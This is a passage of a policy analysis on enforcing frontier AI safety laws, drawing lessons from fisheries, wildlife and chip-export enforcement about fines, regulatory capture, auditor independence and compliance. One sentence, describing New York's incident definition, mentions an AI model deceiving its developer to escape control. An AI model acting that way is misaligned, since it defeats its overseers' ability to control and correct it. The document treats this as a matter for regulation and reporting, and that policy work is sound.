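The fines in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* apply to companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. The attorney general can seek a fine if such a company fails to publish a required document, misleads the public about catastrophic risk, fails to report an incident or breaks its own safety framework. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents but don't face these fines. A false statement isn't a violation if the developer made it reasonably and in good faith.

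Illinois has the same two-step scale, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). California's maximum penalty depends on the severity of the violation but doesn't rise for repeat offenders, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025). Illinois also has the same 72-hour deadline, according to Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act* (2026). Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* reports that the difference between New York's 72 hours and California's 15 days was among the most contentious points in the negotiations.

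California and New York both considered much larger fines than they adopted. An analysis for the California Legislature lists a cut in the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million among the changes to SB 53. New York's fines were originally $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. In March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments that cut them to $1 million and $3 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

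The New York and Illinois fines triple after the first violation, as Ostrom's principle would suggest, but they rise only from $1 million to $3 million. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million in less than an hour and $3 million in less than three. Its maximum fine in the EU would be $300 million. The developer in the earlier invented example, which gained $300 million by skipping a test, would need to commit about 100 separate violations before New York's fines cancelled that gain, even if it were certain to pay every one. New York also forbids large developers to operate without filing a disclosure statement, but the penalty for doing so is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

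New York's law has no provision for counting violations in other states. A developer fined in Illinois could therefore be treated as a first offender in New York, much as a vessel might be if its last port didn't share its inspection report.

The fines could also discourage late reports. Suppose a developer has missed the 72-hour deadline and thinks a concealed incident has a 20 per cent chance of being discovered. If the fine for concealment is $1 million, hiding the incident has an expected cost of $200,000. Reporting it late saves the developer money only if the fine for doing so is below $200,000. New York's attorney general could seek a smaller fine for a developer that comes forward, because the amount depends on severity, but the law doesn't guarantee a reduction.

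New York's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow as well. Most of its categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. An exception is when a model deceives its developer to escape control, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Developers don't have to file incident reports for many smaller failures, which would be the natural occasions for a warning.

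### Nineteen days off the market

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, which makes Claude, to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework for government access to models before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

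A company whose withdrawn models earned $100 million a month would lose about $63 million over 19 days off the market, or 21 times New York's maximum fine for a repeat violation. An authority that can choose only between measures this far apart is likely to punish a moderate violation too lightly or too harshly. Developers know this, so the threat of withdrawal may do little to deter them from moderate violations.

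The withdrawal had two advantages over the other penalties described here. It took effect quickly, whereas the Applied Materials fine came about four years after the shipments. It could also be reversed. A developer would lose some weeks of sales if the withdrawal was a mistake, but Indonesia couldn't give an owner back a sunken boat.

Its deterrent value is harder to judge. A penalty deters particular conduct only if people know which conduct it punishes. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). Without published criteria, developers may become more cautious in general, or may just work harder to stay on good terms with officials.

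### Steps between a fine and a ban

The EU has more intermediate steps than the American states. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, discuss the problem with the developer and accept binding commitments. If those measures aren't enough, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, and finally restrict or withdraw the model. The Commission has had these powers only since August, so there is no record yet of how well the sequence works.

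The evidence from commons and fisheries suggests a scale like this one:

| Step | When to use it | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Warning with a deadline | First late or incomplete report | Coevorden's eight days to brand an animal |
| Fine that grows with the gain | Missed deadline, or a deliberate first offence | Exel's fine per sheep |
| Extra inspections at the developer's expense | Repeated violations | King and Sutinen's targeting of frequent offenders |
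| Suspended ban | Serious violation, with a plan to fix it | The suspended export ban on Applied Materials |
| Partial restriction | Failure to carry out the plan | Refusal of port services to a suspect vessel |
| Withdrawal of the model | Grave danger, or failure of the earlier steps | Indonesia's ban on foreign boats |

Nobody has tested this scale on AI developers, and the support for each step varies. The case for the warning is fairly strong, because most groups surveyed in New England thought accidental violations were common. The Luangwa models support a fine that grows with the gain. The case for extra inspections is indirect but reasonable, given how often detection matters. The suspended ban has the least evidence. Applied Materials has a strong reason to complete its audits, but a single case can't show that the threat works.

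Partial restrictions would provide many of the missing penalties between $3 million and $63 million. A regulator could make a developer switch off one risky function, such as letting the model run code on other people's computers, until the developer had tested it properly. If that function brought in a tenth of the $100 million a month, the restriction would cost $10 million a month and leave most customers unaffected. The developer could also end the restriction by doing the test, whereas testing wouldn't cancel a fine.

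The regulator should apply the early steps consistently, since the two Maharashtra communities that were lax about their penalty scales did badly, but it should be able to skip them for serious offences. A developer that knowingly releases a model capable of helping to build a biological weapon shouldn't get just a warning for a first offence, especially if nobody can undo the release. In AI, the gravity of an offence should probably count for more than repetition. The New England groundfish fleet had nearly 3,400 vessels making trip after trip, so inspectors had many chances to learn who was cheating. A frontier developer may release only a few major models a year, and one violation could win it the lead it wants.

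Penalties that rise with each offence suit frontier developers better than chip smugglers. A large developer can't easily change its name, and it expects to deal with the same regulators for years. A smuggler can get a clean record by setting up a new front company after each fine. Tracing the real owners would help, but where investigators can't find them, confiscation works better because it doesn't depend on the offender's history. The authorities could also put seized chips to legal use, as Prabowo wanted to do with the boats.

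## Who polices the enforcers?

A scale of penalties deters offenders only if officials apply it to everyone. Officials may make exceptions because someone has bribed or pressured them, or because their agency can't function without the companies it polices. These are all forms of enforcement capture, in which enforcement serves those it should police.

### How capture works

Bribery is the simplest form, in which an officer accepts money or favours to ignore an offence, lose evidence or warn an offender about a raid. Industry influence works higher up, where companies shape the rules, the agency's budget or the choice of its leaders. Honest officers then have to enforce weak rules or lack the staff to enforce strong ones. Dependence arises when an agency relies on companies for data, expertise or money, so its officials avoid upsetting them even if nobody asks for a favour.

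Each form can resemble normal business, so it takes specific evidence to identify it:

| Form | Evidence that would point to it | Normal practice it can resemble |
|---|---|---|
| Bribery | Unexplained payments, leaked patrol plans, or an inspector who finds far fewer violations than colleagues in the same area | Letting a first offender off with a warning |
| Industry influence | A rule, budget or case that changes after private contact, against the agency's own evidence | Replying to a public consultation |
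| Dependence | An agency that accepts company figures unchecked, or drops a demand when a company threatens to stop cooperating | Asking a company for records and then checking them |

Ordinary consultation usually concerns a general rule rather than a pending case. Other people can see what a company said and respond to it, and officials give reasons for their decision. An agency that often agrees with an industry isn't necessarily captured, because the industry may be right.

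### What a bribe does to the expected penalty

Becker's formula assumes that an offender who is caught pays the penalty *f*. Suppose that a share *k* of inspectors will accept a smaller bribe *b* instead. The expected penalty falls from *p* × *f* to

*p* × ((1 − *k*) × *f* + *k* × *b*)

In a made-up example, offenders have a 10 per cent chance of being caught, the fine is $10,000 and half the inspectors accept a $2,000 bribe not to report the offence. The bribery lowers the expected penalty from $1,000 to $600.

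Larger fines can make this worse. If the government doubles the fine to $20,000, offenders will pay more to avoid it, and the bribe might rise to $4,000. If that tempts the remaining honest inspectors to take bribes too, the expected penalty falls to $400, less than before the increase. An agency that raises its fines therefore has more reason to watch its own staff.

A tip-off can be worth more to an offender than a bribe after capture, because it lowers the chance of capture, *p*. If knowing where the patrols are cuts *p* from 10 to 2 per cent, the expected penalty for a $10,000 fine falls from $1,000 to $200, even if every officer on patrol is honest.

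### Lie detectors in the rhino reserves

Corrupt staff in the reserves around Kruger gave poachers such tip-offs. Kuiper and colleagues also describe corruption among the police and in the courts, so a gang that rangers caught could still escape punishment.

The reserves responded by carrying out 5,562 polygraph (lie detector) tests between 2017 and 2023, and dismissed 129 staff after failed tests suggested they were working with syndicates. A polygraph records breathing, pulse and sweating while an examiner asks questions. These are signs of stress, so the test can wrongly flag honest rangers who are nervous and miss dishonest ones who stay calm.

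*The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by the US National Research Council, found that polygraph tests about a specific incident can do much better than chance, though far from perfectly, and that general screening of employees is less reliable. The council gave the example of a fairly accurate test used on 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. Examiners could set the test to catch eight of the spies, but about 1,600 loyal employees would fail too. Reducing that number to about 40 would mean catching only two spies.

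The same error rates give a better result where corruption is more common. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 reserve staff work with poachers. On the sensitive setting, 40 of them would fail, along with about 150 honest colleagues. On the strict setting, about 14 people would fail, ten of them guilty, and the other 40 guilty staff would keep their jobs.

On the sensitive setting, honest staff would have failed roughly 900 of 5,562 tests. The reserves dismissed only 129 people, so they probably used a stricter standard or looked for other evidence first. The dismissals don't prove that all 129 were guilty or show how many corrupt staff passed. A manager could treat a failed test as a lead, like a gap in a vessel's track, and check phone or bank records before dismissing anyone. Testing may also deter staff who believe it works, though only dehorning clearly reduced poaching in these reserves.

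A cheaper precaution is to tell fewer people about patrol plans. If 20 people know a plan and each has a 3 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 46 per cent. If only four people know, the chance is 11 per cent. A chip regulator could likewise limit who sees its list of data centres due for inspection, without testing anyone's honesty.

### Inspectors and observers at sea

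Fisheries inspectors face similar temptations. The political scientist Aksel Sundström interviewed people in South African small-scale fisheries for *Corruption in the Commons* (2013), and they described bribery between fishers and inspectors. Confidential interviews suit this subject because neither side of a bribe has a reason to report it. They are better at showing how bribery works than how common it is, since people may exaggerate rumours or hide their own part. Bribery can also lead fishers who don't pay bribes to break the law, because they have less reason to obey if they think competitors are bribing their way out of fines.

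On-board observers are in a harder position than inspectors. An observer may spend weeks at sea with a crew whose income depends on what the observer writes down, and can't leave after an argument. Crews have offered observers money and threatened them. Keith Davis, an American observer, disappeared from a cargo ship in the Pacific in 2015, and investigators never established what happened.

How observers are hired can add to the pressure. In Alaska's groundfish fisheries, boat owners traditionally hired observers through private contractors. Owners of mid-sized boats had to carry an observer on 30 per cent of their fishing days, but could choose which days. An owner could therefore comply with the rule while hiding the worst catches, by taking the observer only on the cleanest trips.

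In 2013, the National Marine Fisheries Service began hiring the observers itself and picking trips at random for boats that don't need an observer on every trip. Owners still pay, through a fee based on the value of their catch, but they no longer choose the observer or the trip. The change can't protect an observer from threats at sea, and the program's budget shrinks when fish prices fall.

### Fishing interests on the council

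In the United States, fishing interests also help write the rules. Congress created eight regional councils in 1976 to draw up plans for fisheries in federal waters. State governors nominate people for many of the seats, and the Commerce Secretary chooses among them. Thomas Okey (2003) found in *Membership of the Eight Regional Fishery Management Councils in the United States* that commercial and recreational fishing interests dominated the appointed seats. Okey argued that this left the wider public, which owns the fish, under-represented.

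The industry's seats gave it an opportunity to bend the rules, but researchers would have to compare the councils' decisions with the scientific advice they received to show that it did. Cod were depleted under New England's council, while the North Pacific council, which also has many fishing members, has long kept its catch limits within its scientists' recommendations. Industry seats alone therefore can't explain the failure in New England.

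There is a good case for keeping some of these seats. Skippers know which gear rules would be unworkable and where boats are likely to cheat. They may also accept limits more readily from a body that includes people like them; King and Sutinen linked weakening compliance in New England to rules that fishers considered arbitrary.

In 2006, Congress made a sensible compromise by barring the councils from setting catch limits above the level their scientific advisers recommend. Fishers on the councils can still argue about how to divide the catch and which nets to allow. Members also have to disclose their financial interests and abstain from votes that would significantly affect them.

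An AI regulator could use the same division. Developers could advise on how to test a model, while independent scientists set the maximum risk it may pose. The case for giving developers a vote is weaker than it is for fishers. A fisher whose council allows too much fishing will eventually catch less, whereas most of the damage from an unsafe model could fall on people with no connection to the developer.

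### The Megaspeed inquiry

In November 2026, members of Congress began asking whether industry influence had affected a chip-diversion investigation into Megaspeed. The Singaporean company had imported about 50,000 more Nvidia chips than Nvidia could later find.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) gives the government's account. Commerce opened the investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025, it asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean officials and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

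*Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that relied largely on unnamed officials. In August 2025, Nvidia's top lawyer reportedly emailed the agents on the case, saying that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, had given the company permission to contact them. The agents declined a meeting and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to follow procedure strictly. Some officials thought the contact had broken procedure and might taint the case. The Justice Department later asked Commerce to pause its investigation.

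Nvidia replied that it consults officials to answer questions, provide information and ask for guidance, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026). BIS said it follows the rules in all its enforcement, and Megaspeed said it obeys export law.

A personal connection between the two companies is another reason to examine Nvidia's contact with the investigators. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators noted that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had acknowledged a close relationship with a Megaspeed executive. American authorities suspect the Megaspeed executive of spying for China, which China denies. The relationship doesn't show that Nvidia's contact with the investigators changed the case.

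Members of both parties in Congress are questioning the Commerce Department. Two House Democrats wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 19 November, asking whether the department had let Nvidia interfere with enforcement. A day earlier, the Republican chairman of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce had asked Nvidia and the department for briefings (*Chairman Guthrie Requests Briefings from Nvidia and Department of Commerce Over Megaspeed*). Lutnick is due to give a sworn interview to the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December. Stanciuc (2026), in *Lutnick looks forward to ‘clearing the air’ on Nvidia on 17 December*, adds that House Democrats are examining whether the interests of Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm Lutnick used to run, influenced decisions on chip exports.

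The main claims have very different support. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) separates allegations from official records, and the position in early December was roughly this:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Commerce investigated Megaspeed, and the Justice Department then took the lead | Official statement |
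| Nvidia's lawyer contacted the investigators and cited Kessler's permission | Unnamed Commerce official |
| The contact caused Commerce to stop work | Allegation, with no public document that proves it |
| An official took money | No payment on record |
| Megaspeed diverted chips to China | Under investigation, with no charges announced |

The transfer may be innocent, since prosecutors often take over when a case becomes criminal and may ask other investigators to pause so that the two inquiries don't interfere. To show capture, Congress would need evidence that the Justice Department made its request because of Nvidia's emails, or that Commerce treated Megaspeed more gently than similar suspects. The dates and wording of the request would help. If the report is accurate, the agents' refusal to meet Nvidia's lawyer was a safeguard that worked.

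Commerce also took until November 2026 to blacklist Megaspeed, 17 months after Nvidia had put the company on its own "no sell" list. EconoTimes' *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Dec. 10 on Nvidia Chip Export Case* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Treasury and three other parts of the government had supported the blacklisting for months. This is stronger evidence of delay than an anonymous quotation because a cabinet member said it publicly. The reason for the delay isn't clear from his statement. It could have been favouritism, caution about the criminal case or ordinary disagreement.

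The case shows how much BIS depends on Nvidia, even if every official behaved properly. Investigators asked the company for its sales records, and BIS also uses Nvidia's tracking data in its audits. A fisheries agency would be in a similar position if it had to ask a trawler builder which customers had fished illegally. BIS could reduce this dependence by checking Nvidia's figures against customs records and its own inspections.

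### Chip controls as a bargaining tool

In December 2025, President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China. Ron Wyden and Richard Neal, senior Democrats on the congressional tax committees, describe the arrangement in a letter published by the Senate Committee on Finance (2026). The chips travel from Taiwan to the United States for a security review, the government collects a 25 per cent tariff, and Nvidia then exports them to China under licence. Wyden and Neal call this an unconstitutional export tax and allege that the Commerce Department approved buyers with no physical presence at their listed addresses. Neither claim is a court finding.

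The tariff gives the government a financial reason to approve sales that its own rules are supposed to limit. In the CyberScoop opinion article *We're only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg* (2026), Jack Burnham puts federal spending on export-control enforcement in 2025 at $122 million. The 25 per cent tariff would raise the same amount from $488 million of chip sales. BIS agents don't receive the money, so the conflict of interest is weaker than if they earned a commission, but their superiors may still care about the revenue.

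The government has also bargained with export controls more directly, as in its 2025 truce with China over rare earths. An elected government may openly decide that a trade deal is worth more than a rule, and that alone isn't capture. Dropping a prosecution for a concession would be worse, because smugglers would learn that their chance of punishment depended on diplomacy. Burnham warned against this before Trump's 2026 trip to Beijing, but offered no evidence that it had happened.

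Secrecy makes it difficult to look for favouritism in the testing of AI models. In early November, the administration was still refusing to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) had urged it to do so in September, arguing that Congress needed the document to write laws and that the public had to be able to oversee the government. The refusal doesn't prove that officials favoured any company. The test questions should stay secret, but the government could publish its criteria and decisions without them. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether it treats developers with equally risky models the same way.

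### Who hires the AI auditors?

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments, in September 2026. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes its terms as an invitation to the companies to police themselves. In December, they agreed to some deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

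- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The companies choose their own auditors and presumably pay them. They must hire the auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. Because these standards are internal, an auditor could be checking a developer against rules that the developer wrote. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and none of the dated commitments requires a company to publish the results.

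An auditor who depends on the client for future work has a reason to be lenient. If a contract is worth $3 million a year and a critical report raises the chance of losing it by 50 percentage points, the report costs the auditor an average of $1.5 million for each year the contract would have continued. A good reputation also has value, but only if outsiders can find out which auditors missed serious problems. The whole scheme has only six clients, so losing one could badly hurt a specialised firm.

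An Illinois law will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). A legal duty is clearly better than a voluntary promise because a developer can't simply abandon it. But "independent" can mean only that the auditor isn't part of the developer. If developers choose and pay the auditors, as companies usually do for their financial accounts, the Illinois audits will have the same conflict of interest as those under the Accord.

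### Changing who pays the auditor

The best evidence on this conflict comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to commission yearly pollution audits and chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that tested a different system with 473 plants. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other inspectors checked the auditors' work by repeating some of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

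Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a kind of air pollution, but independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. The new system made auditors about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit, and the plants audited under it reduced their pollution.

This is strong evidence for changing how auditors are chosen and paid, though the experiment tested the changes together and can't fully separate their effects. The experiment also concerned pollution, which inspectors could measure again. An AI auditor may have to judge whether a developer's safety plan is adequate, and that is harder to check. Regulators could still have a second team repeat a sample of the model tests.

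Illinois or the White House could copy much of this system. Developers would pay a levy into a common fund, which a public body would use to hire and assign auditors, much as the fisheries service does with observers in Alaska. Pooled funding removes the auditor's fear of losing a client, but the body that controls the pool must itself be independent. Random assignment would be less useful than in Gujarat because few organisations can test a frontier model. If only three are qualified, a developer can quickly get to know them all.

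Rotation limits how close an auditor and a client become. An auditor who expects a successor next year also has a reason not to hide anything the successor might find. American law requires the lead partner on a public company's financial audit to change every five years, while the EU generally requires companies to change the whole audit firm after ten. But each new auditor has to learn how the client works. For frontier AI, changing the lead auditor every few years seems more practical than changing the auditing organisation, at least until there are more qualified auditors.

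Publishing the results takes little effort and would make the other remedies work better. Buyers and insurers could act on a bad report, and later accidents would show which auditors had been too generous. Developers can fairly object to publishing trade secrets or instructions for misusing a model, but a public summary could leave those out and still give the tests performed, the failures found and the limits on the auditor's access.

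### Insiders and outsiders

Audits can miss what employees know. California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report catastrophic risks, and requires large developers to set up an anonymous reporting channel. The protection mainly covers staff whose job is to manage the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a falsified test may have less protection, so the law would be stronger if it covered every employee and contractor.

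Shipping provides a useful precedent for rewarding people who report violations. When a ship illegally dumps oil at sea, the crew are often the only witnesses, and American courts can award them up to half of the resulting fine. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects in large cases. At that rate, someone who exposed the Applied Materials shipments could have received between $25 million and $76 million. Rewards would be a weaker incentive under California's AI law. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so a 30 per cent reward would be at most $300,000. Many researchers at frontier developers earn that in less than a year, so protection against dismissal probably matters more to them.

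Whistleblowers inside the enforcement agency need protection too. The reported contact between Nvidia and BIS in August 2025 became public only in November 2026, after officials spoke to journalists anonymously. A secure way for agents to report political or commercial pressure to an inspector general or to Congress might have revealed the contact sooner. It would also have created a record at the time, which is easier to check than an unnamed official's memory.

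Outside monitors can follow what an agency does with its cases. The Last Great Ape Organization, a charity in Cameroon, helps the authorities arrest wildlife traffickers and then tracks the cases through the courts. By its own count, it has encountered bribery attempts in 85 per cent of its field arrest operations. Few of those attempts would have left any record if no one had been following each case. In 2017, Indonesia began publishing its vessel-tracking data through Global Fishing Watch so that outsiders could spot suspicious boats and ask what the government had done about them.

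A monitor for chip controls could follow a sample of investigations from the first tip to the final decision, record every contact from a company with a stake in the case, and ask for a written reason when officials pause or transfer a case. Much of this would have to stay confidential until the case ended, but the monitor could publish totals every year. For model testing, the UK AI Security Institute is a partial example of an outside monitor. It is a government body that doesn't earn its income from developers, but it depends on them for access to their unreleased models.

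## How can many small operators be brought to comply?

Small fishing operators are too numerous to monitor individually, though an outside monitor can follow a few large investigations. Small-scale fisheries support the livelihoods of some 200 million people, according to Cinner and colleagues (2012). Many of them land their catch on open beaches, so an inspector can't wait for them in a port. The waters can also be vast, as in the American Pacific Islands region, which covers 1.7 million square nautical miles according to NOAA Fisheries' *An Integrated Compliance Approach Could Improve Fisheries Management in NOAA's Largest Region* (2020).

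Catching a small offender also achieves little. In an invented example, 10,000 fishers each take 50 kilograms a year over their limit, or 500 tonnes in total. An agency that stops 100 of them saves only 5 tonnes a year, unless others hear about it and stop too. A fine that a poor household can pay may not cover the cost of the case.

Among hunters, the small operators are those who set snares for food. Duffy and St John say they should be handled differently from organised gangs, as the Luangwa research also suggested. Subsistence hunting usually does little damage to wildlife populations, though a snare set for an antelope can also kill a lion or a wild dog.

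In AI, the small operators are people and small companies that download an open-weight model, modify it and offer the result to others. Most do nothing dangerous, and regulators have no list of them.

### Why people obey when nobody is watching

In many fisheries, the chance of being caught for a violation is below 1 per cent, yet 50 to 90 per cent of fishers normally comply. In *Blue Water Crime*, Kuperan and Sutinen (1998) take these figures from earlier studies and argue that deterrence alone can't explain this level of compliance, just as it couldn't in New England.

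The psychologist Tom Tyler developed the main rival account of compliance from a survey of people in Chicago. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he argued that people obey an authority when they see it as legitimate, meaning that it has the right to tell them what to do. Fair procedures affected legitimacy more than favourable results did. People who felt officials had listened to them and treated them consistently were more willing to accept a decision they disliked.

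Whether a fisher obeys a rule also depends on whether others do. A fisher who obeys a closed season while the neighbours ignore it loses fish to them and protects very little. Suppose that each fisher in a village will obey only if at least half of the others do. If 60 per cent obey this year, the rest will join them next year, but if only 40 per cent obey, everyone will soon be cheating. When a village is close to the threshold, a few visible cheats can therefore determine whether everyone complies or no one does.

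### Trawlers inside the five-mile line

Kuperan and Sutinen tested both accounts on 318 trawler fishermen in Malaysia, where the law banned trawling within five miles of the coast. About 75 per cent admitted to fishing there at least once during the year. In Terengganu, one of four areas studied, an hour's trawling inshore brought in about ten times as much as an hour offshore, and the fishermen spent an average of 102 days a year in the forbidden zone. In Perak, where inshore trawling paid only about 30 per cent more, the average was 21 days.

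A fisherman's gain from cheating, his moral reasoning (which interviewers scored from his answers to a dilemma), and his estimate of how many others were cheating all predicted both whether he broke the rule and how often. Fishermen who thought punishment was more likely fished illegally on fewer days, but the perceived chance of punishment had no clear effect on whether they cheated at all.

The evidence that legitimacy mattered was much weaker. The study used 12 measures of legitimacy, half about the rule's results and half about procedures. Fishermen who thought the ban benefited everyone broke it less, and those who felt officials had considered their views spent fewer days inshore. But most of the procedural measures had no consistent effect. Fishermen who agreed that the government was right to impose the ban broke it more often, perhaps because those who cheat benefit when the ban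 keeps everyone else out. Kuperan and Sutinen concluded that the rule's results mattered more than procedures, the opposite of Tyler's finding, though they suspected their measures of legitimacy were poor.

The finding about peers also needs some caution. Someone who cheats has a reason to tell an interviewer that everybody does it, so their estimate of how many others cheat may be an excuse for their own cheating rather than a cause of it. *Regulatory Compliance in Lake Victoria Fisheries* (2010), a study of mesh-size rules in Tanzania, nevertheless reached a similar overall result. It supports the deterrence model, but finds that the model explains much more when it also includes morality, peer pressure, legitimacy and involvement in making the rules.

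Neither account makes enforcement unnecessary. In a paper for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, Stuart estimates that 10 per cent of fishers nearly always comply, 80 per cent comply if incentives and social influence are strong enough, and 10 per cent deliberately break the rules. These shares vary widely, as the Malaysian case shows. But as in New England, people who are willing to comply may stop if deliberate rule-breakers can cheat openly.

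### Letting fishers help run the fishery

If people obey rules they consider their own, an agency might get more compliance by sharing power with fishers than by buying patrol boats. Under co-management, fishers and the government run a fishery together. The fishers may help set the rules, monitor fishing or decide how to divide the catch.

*Leadership, social capital and incentives promote successful fisheries* (Gutiérrez, Hilborn and Defeo, 2011) scored 130 co-managed fisheries on eight outcomes, such as sustainable catches, more abundant fish and higher prices. Forty per cent did well on at least six outcomes and another 25 per cent on four or five, while 17 per cent achieved at most one. Strong local leadership was the best predictor of success, followed by quotas for individuals or communities and by social cohesion, while enforcement mechanisms were less important.

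The sample behind these good results had no comparison group of fisheries that the government ran alone. Communities that already cooperate are more likely to take up co-management, which could make it look more effective than it is. Suppose, for illustration, that 70 per cent of cohesive villages and 20 per cent of divided villages keep their fish stocks healthy, whoever is in charge. If 90 per cent of co-managed villages are cohesive but only 30 per cent of other villages are, then 65 per cent of co-managed villages will succeed, compared with 35 per cent of the others. Co-management would appear to raise the success rate by 30 percentage points without having any effect.

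Cinner and colleagues add that co-management can create new incentives for overfishing and make existing inequality worse. For instance, a few families who control a village's committee may capture enforcement by writing the rules to suit themselves.

Wildlife programmes have a mixed record as well. In Tanzania, groups of villages can set aside land as a Wildlife Management Area and share the income from tourism. Derek Lee and Monica Bond found more wildlife and fewer livestock in one of these areas, Randilen, than on comparable land without such management. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one area, and it has the same selection problem because villages choose whether to join.

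Programmes can also misjudge why people hunt. Duffy and St John describe research on a project in the Serengeti that gave local people legal game meat to reduce their reason to poach. The project was unlikely to work for long, because people could sell meat and would go back to hunting after a bad harvest. Colonial governments had also taken away many Africans' right to hunt to protect sport hunting by Europeans, and some communities still consider the law against their hunting illegitimate. New rules imposed from outside can also weaken local customs that already protected animals.

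Random assignment can remove the selection problem. Slough, Kopas and Urpelainen (2021) ran a randomised experiment on forest monitoring in 76 indigenous communities in the Peruvian Amazon. About half received satellite alerts of forest clearing, along with training and pay for local people to patrol. Forest loss in those communities was about half that in the others in the first year, but only about a fifth lower in the second. This is the best evidence here that community policing can itself reduce damage. But these communities had paid monitors, recognised land and members who knew each other.

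### A fleet threatened with closure

A government can also try to create peer pressure by making a whole group liable for its members' violations. The United States did this with gillnet boats off New England. Harbour porpoises drown in the nets, so since 1999 the boats have had to attach pingers, small devices whose sound keeps porpoises away. In a controlled trial, pingers cut porpoise deaths by 92 per cent, but *Effect of pingers on harbour porpoise (Phocoena phocoena) bycatch* puts the reduction in ordinary fishing at 50 to 70 per cent, partly because many boats didn't use pingers properly.

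*Behavioral responses to competing incentives and disincentives* (Bisack and Clay, 2021) explains why individual penalties had little effect. A full set of pingers cost about $8,000, the same as the maximum fine, and a first unintentional offence could cost as little as $200. The authorities prosecuted only two pinger cases from 2010 to 2018, and one ended in a written warning. Between 1999 and 2007, compliance ranged from 10 to 77 per cent, depending on the area.

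In 2010, the government announced that it would close large areas to every gillnet boat if too many porpoises died. According to Courthouse News, the limit along the coast of the Gulf of Maine was 0.031 porpoises per tonne of fish over two consecutive seasons, or about one porpoise for every 32 tonnes.

In theory, each boat still had a reason to leave compliance to others. Suppose that a closure would cost each boat $30,000, and that one boat's pingers reduce the chance of closure by 1 percentage point. The owner would then spend $8,000 on pingers to save an average of $300. If all the boats comply and prevent the closure, each saves $30,000. This is the same problem as in Hardin's pasture, and the threat of closure can overcome it only if the boats put pressure on each other.

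Compliance did rise, and by 2012 observers found the right number of pingers on 79 per cent of the strings they checked. Bisack and Clay's data on individual boats show who changed:

| Boats with observers on board | 2009–10 | 2012–13 |
|---|---|---|
| No pingers missing | 19 | 33 |
| One pinger missing | 11 | 10 |
| Several pingers missing | 26 | 13 |

Boats with one pinger missing hardly responded. Skippers explained in focus groups that the last pinger on a string tended to swing out of the water and hit someone on the head. They left it off for safety and didn't consider this cheating. A higher penalty would have been the wrong remedy for them, but a better-designed pinger might have helped.

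The study can't prove that the threat caused the improvement, because there was no similar fleet without the threat for comparison. Skippers may also have been more careful because an observer was on board. But peers seem to have mattered. If other boats in the same port had violations, an otherwise average boat was 45 percentage points less likely to have all its pingers. Regular visits from observers raised the chance of having them all by 37 points, even though observers don't report violations to the police. Belonging to one of the fleet's new fishing cooperatives had no clear effect, although some threatened to expel members who broke the pinger rules.

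Few skippers wanted to police each other formally. Asked what they would do if they saw a violation, 57 per cent of those in the focus groups said they would do nothing, 36 per cent said they would confront the person and 7 per cent said they would call the authorities.

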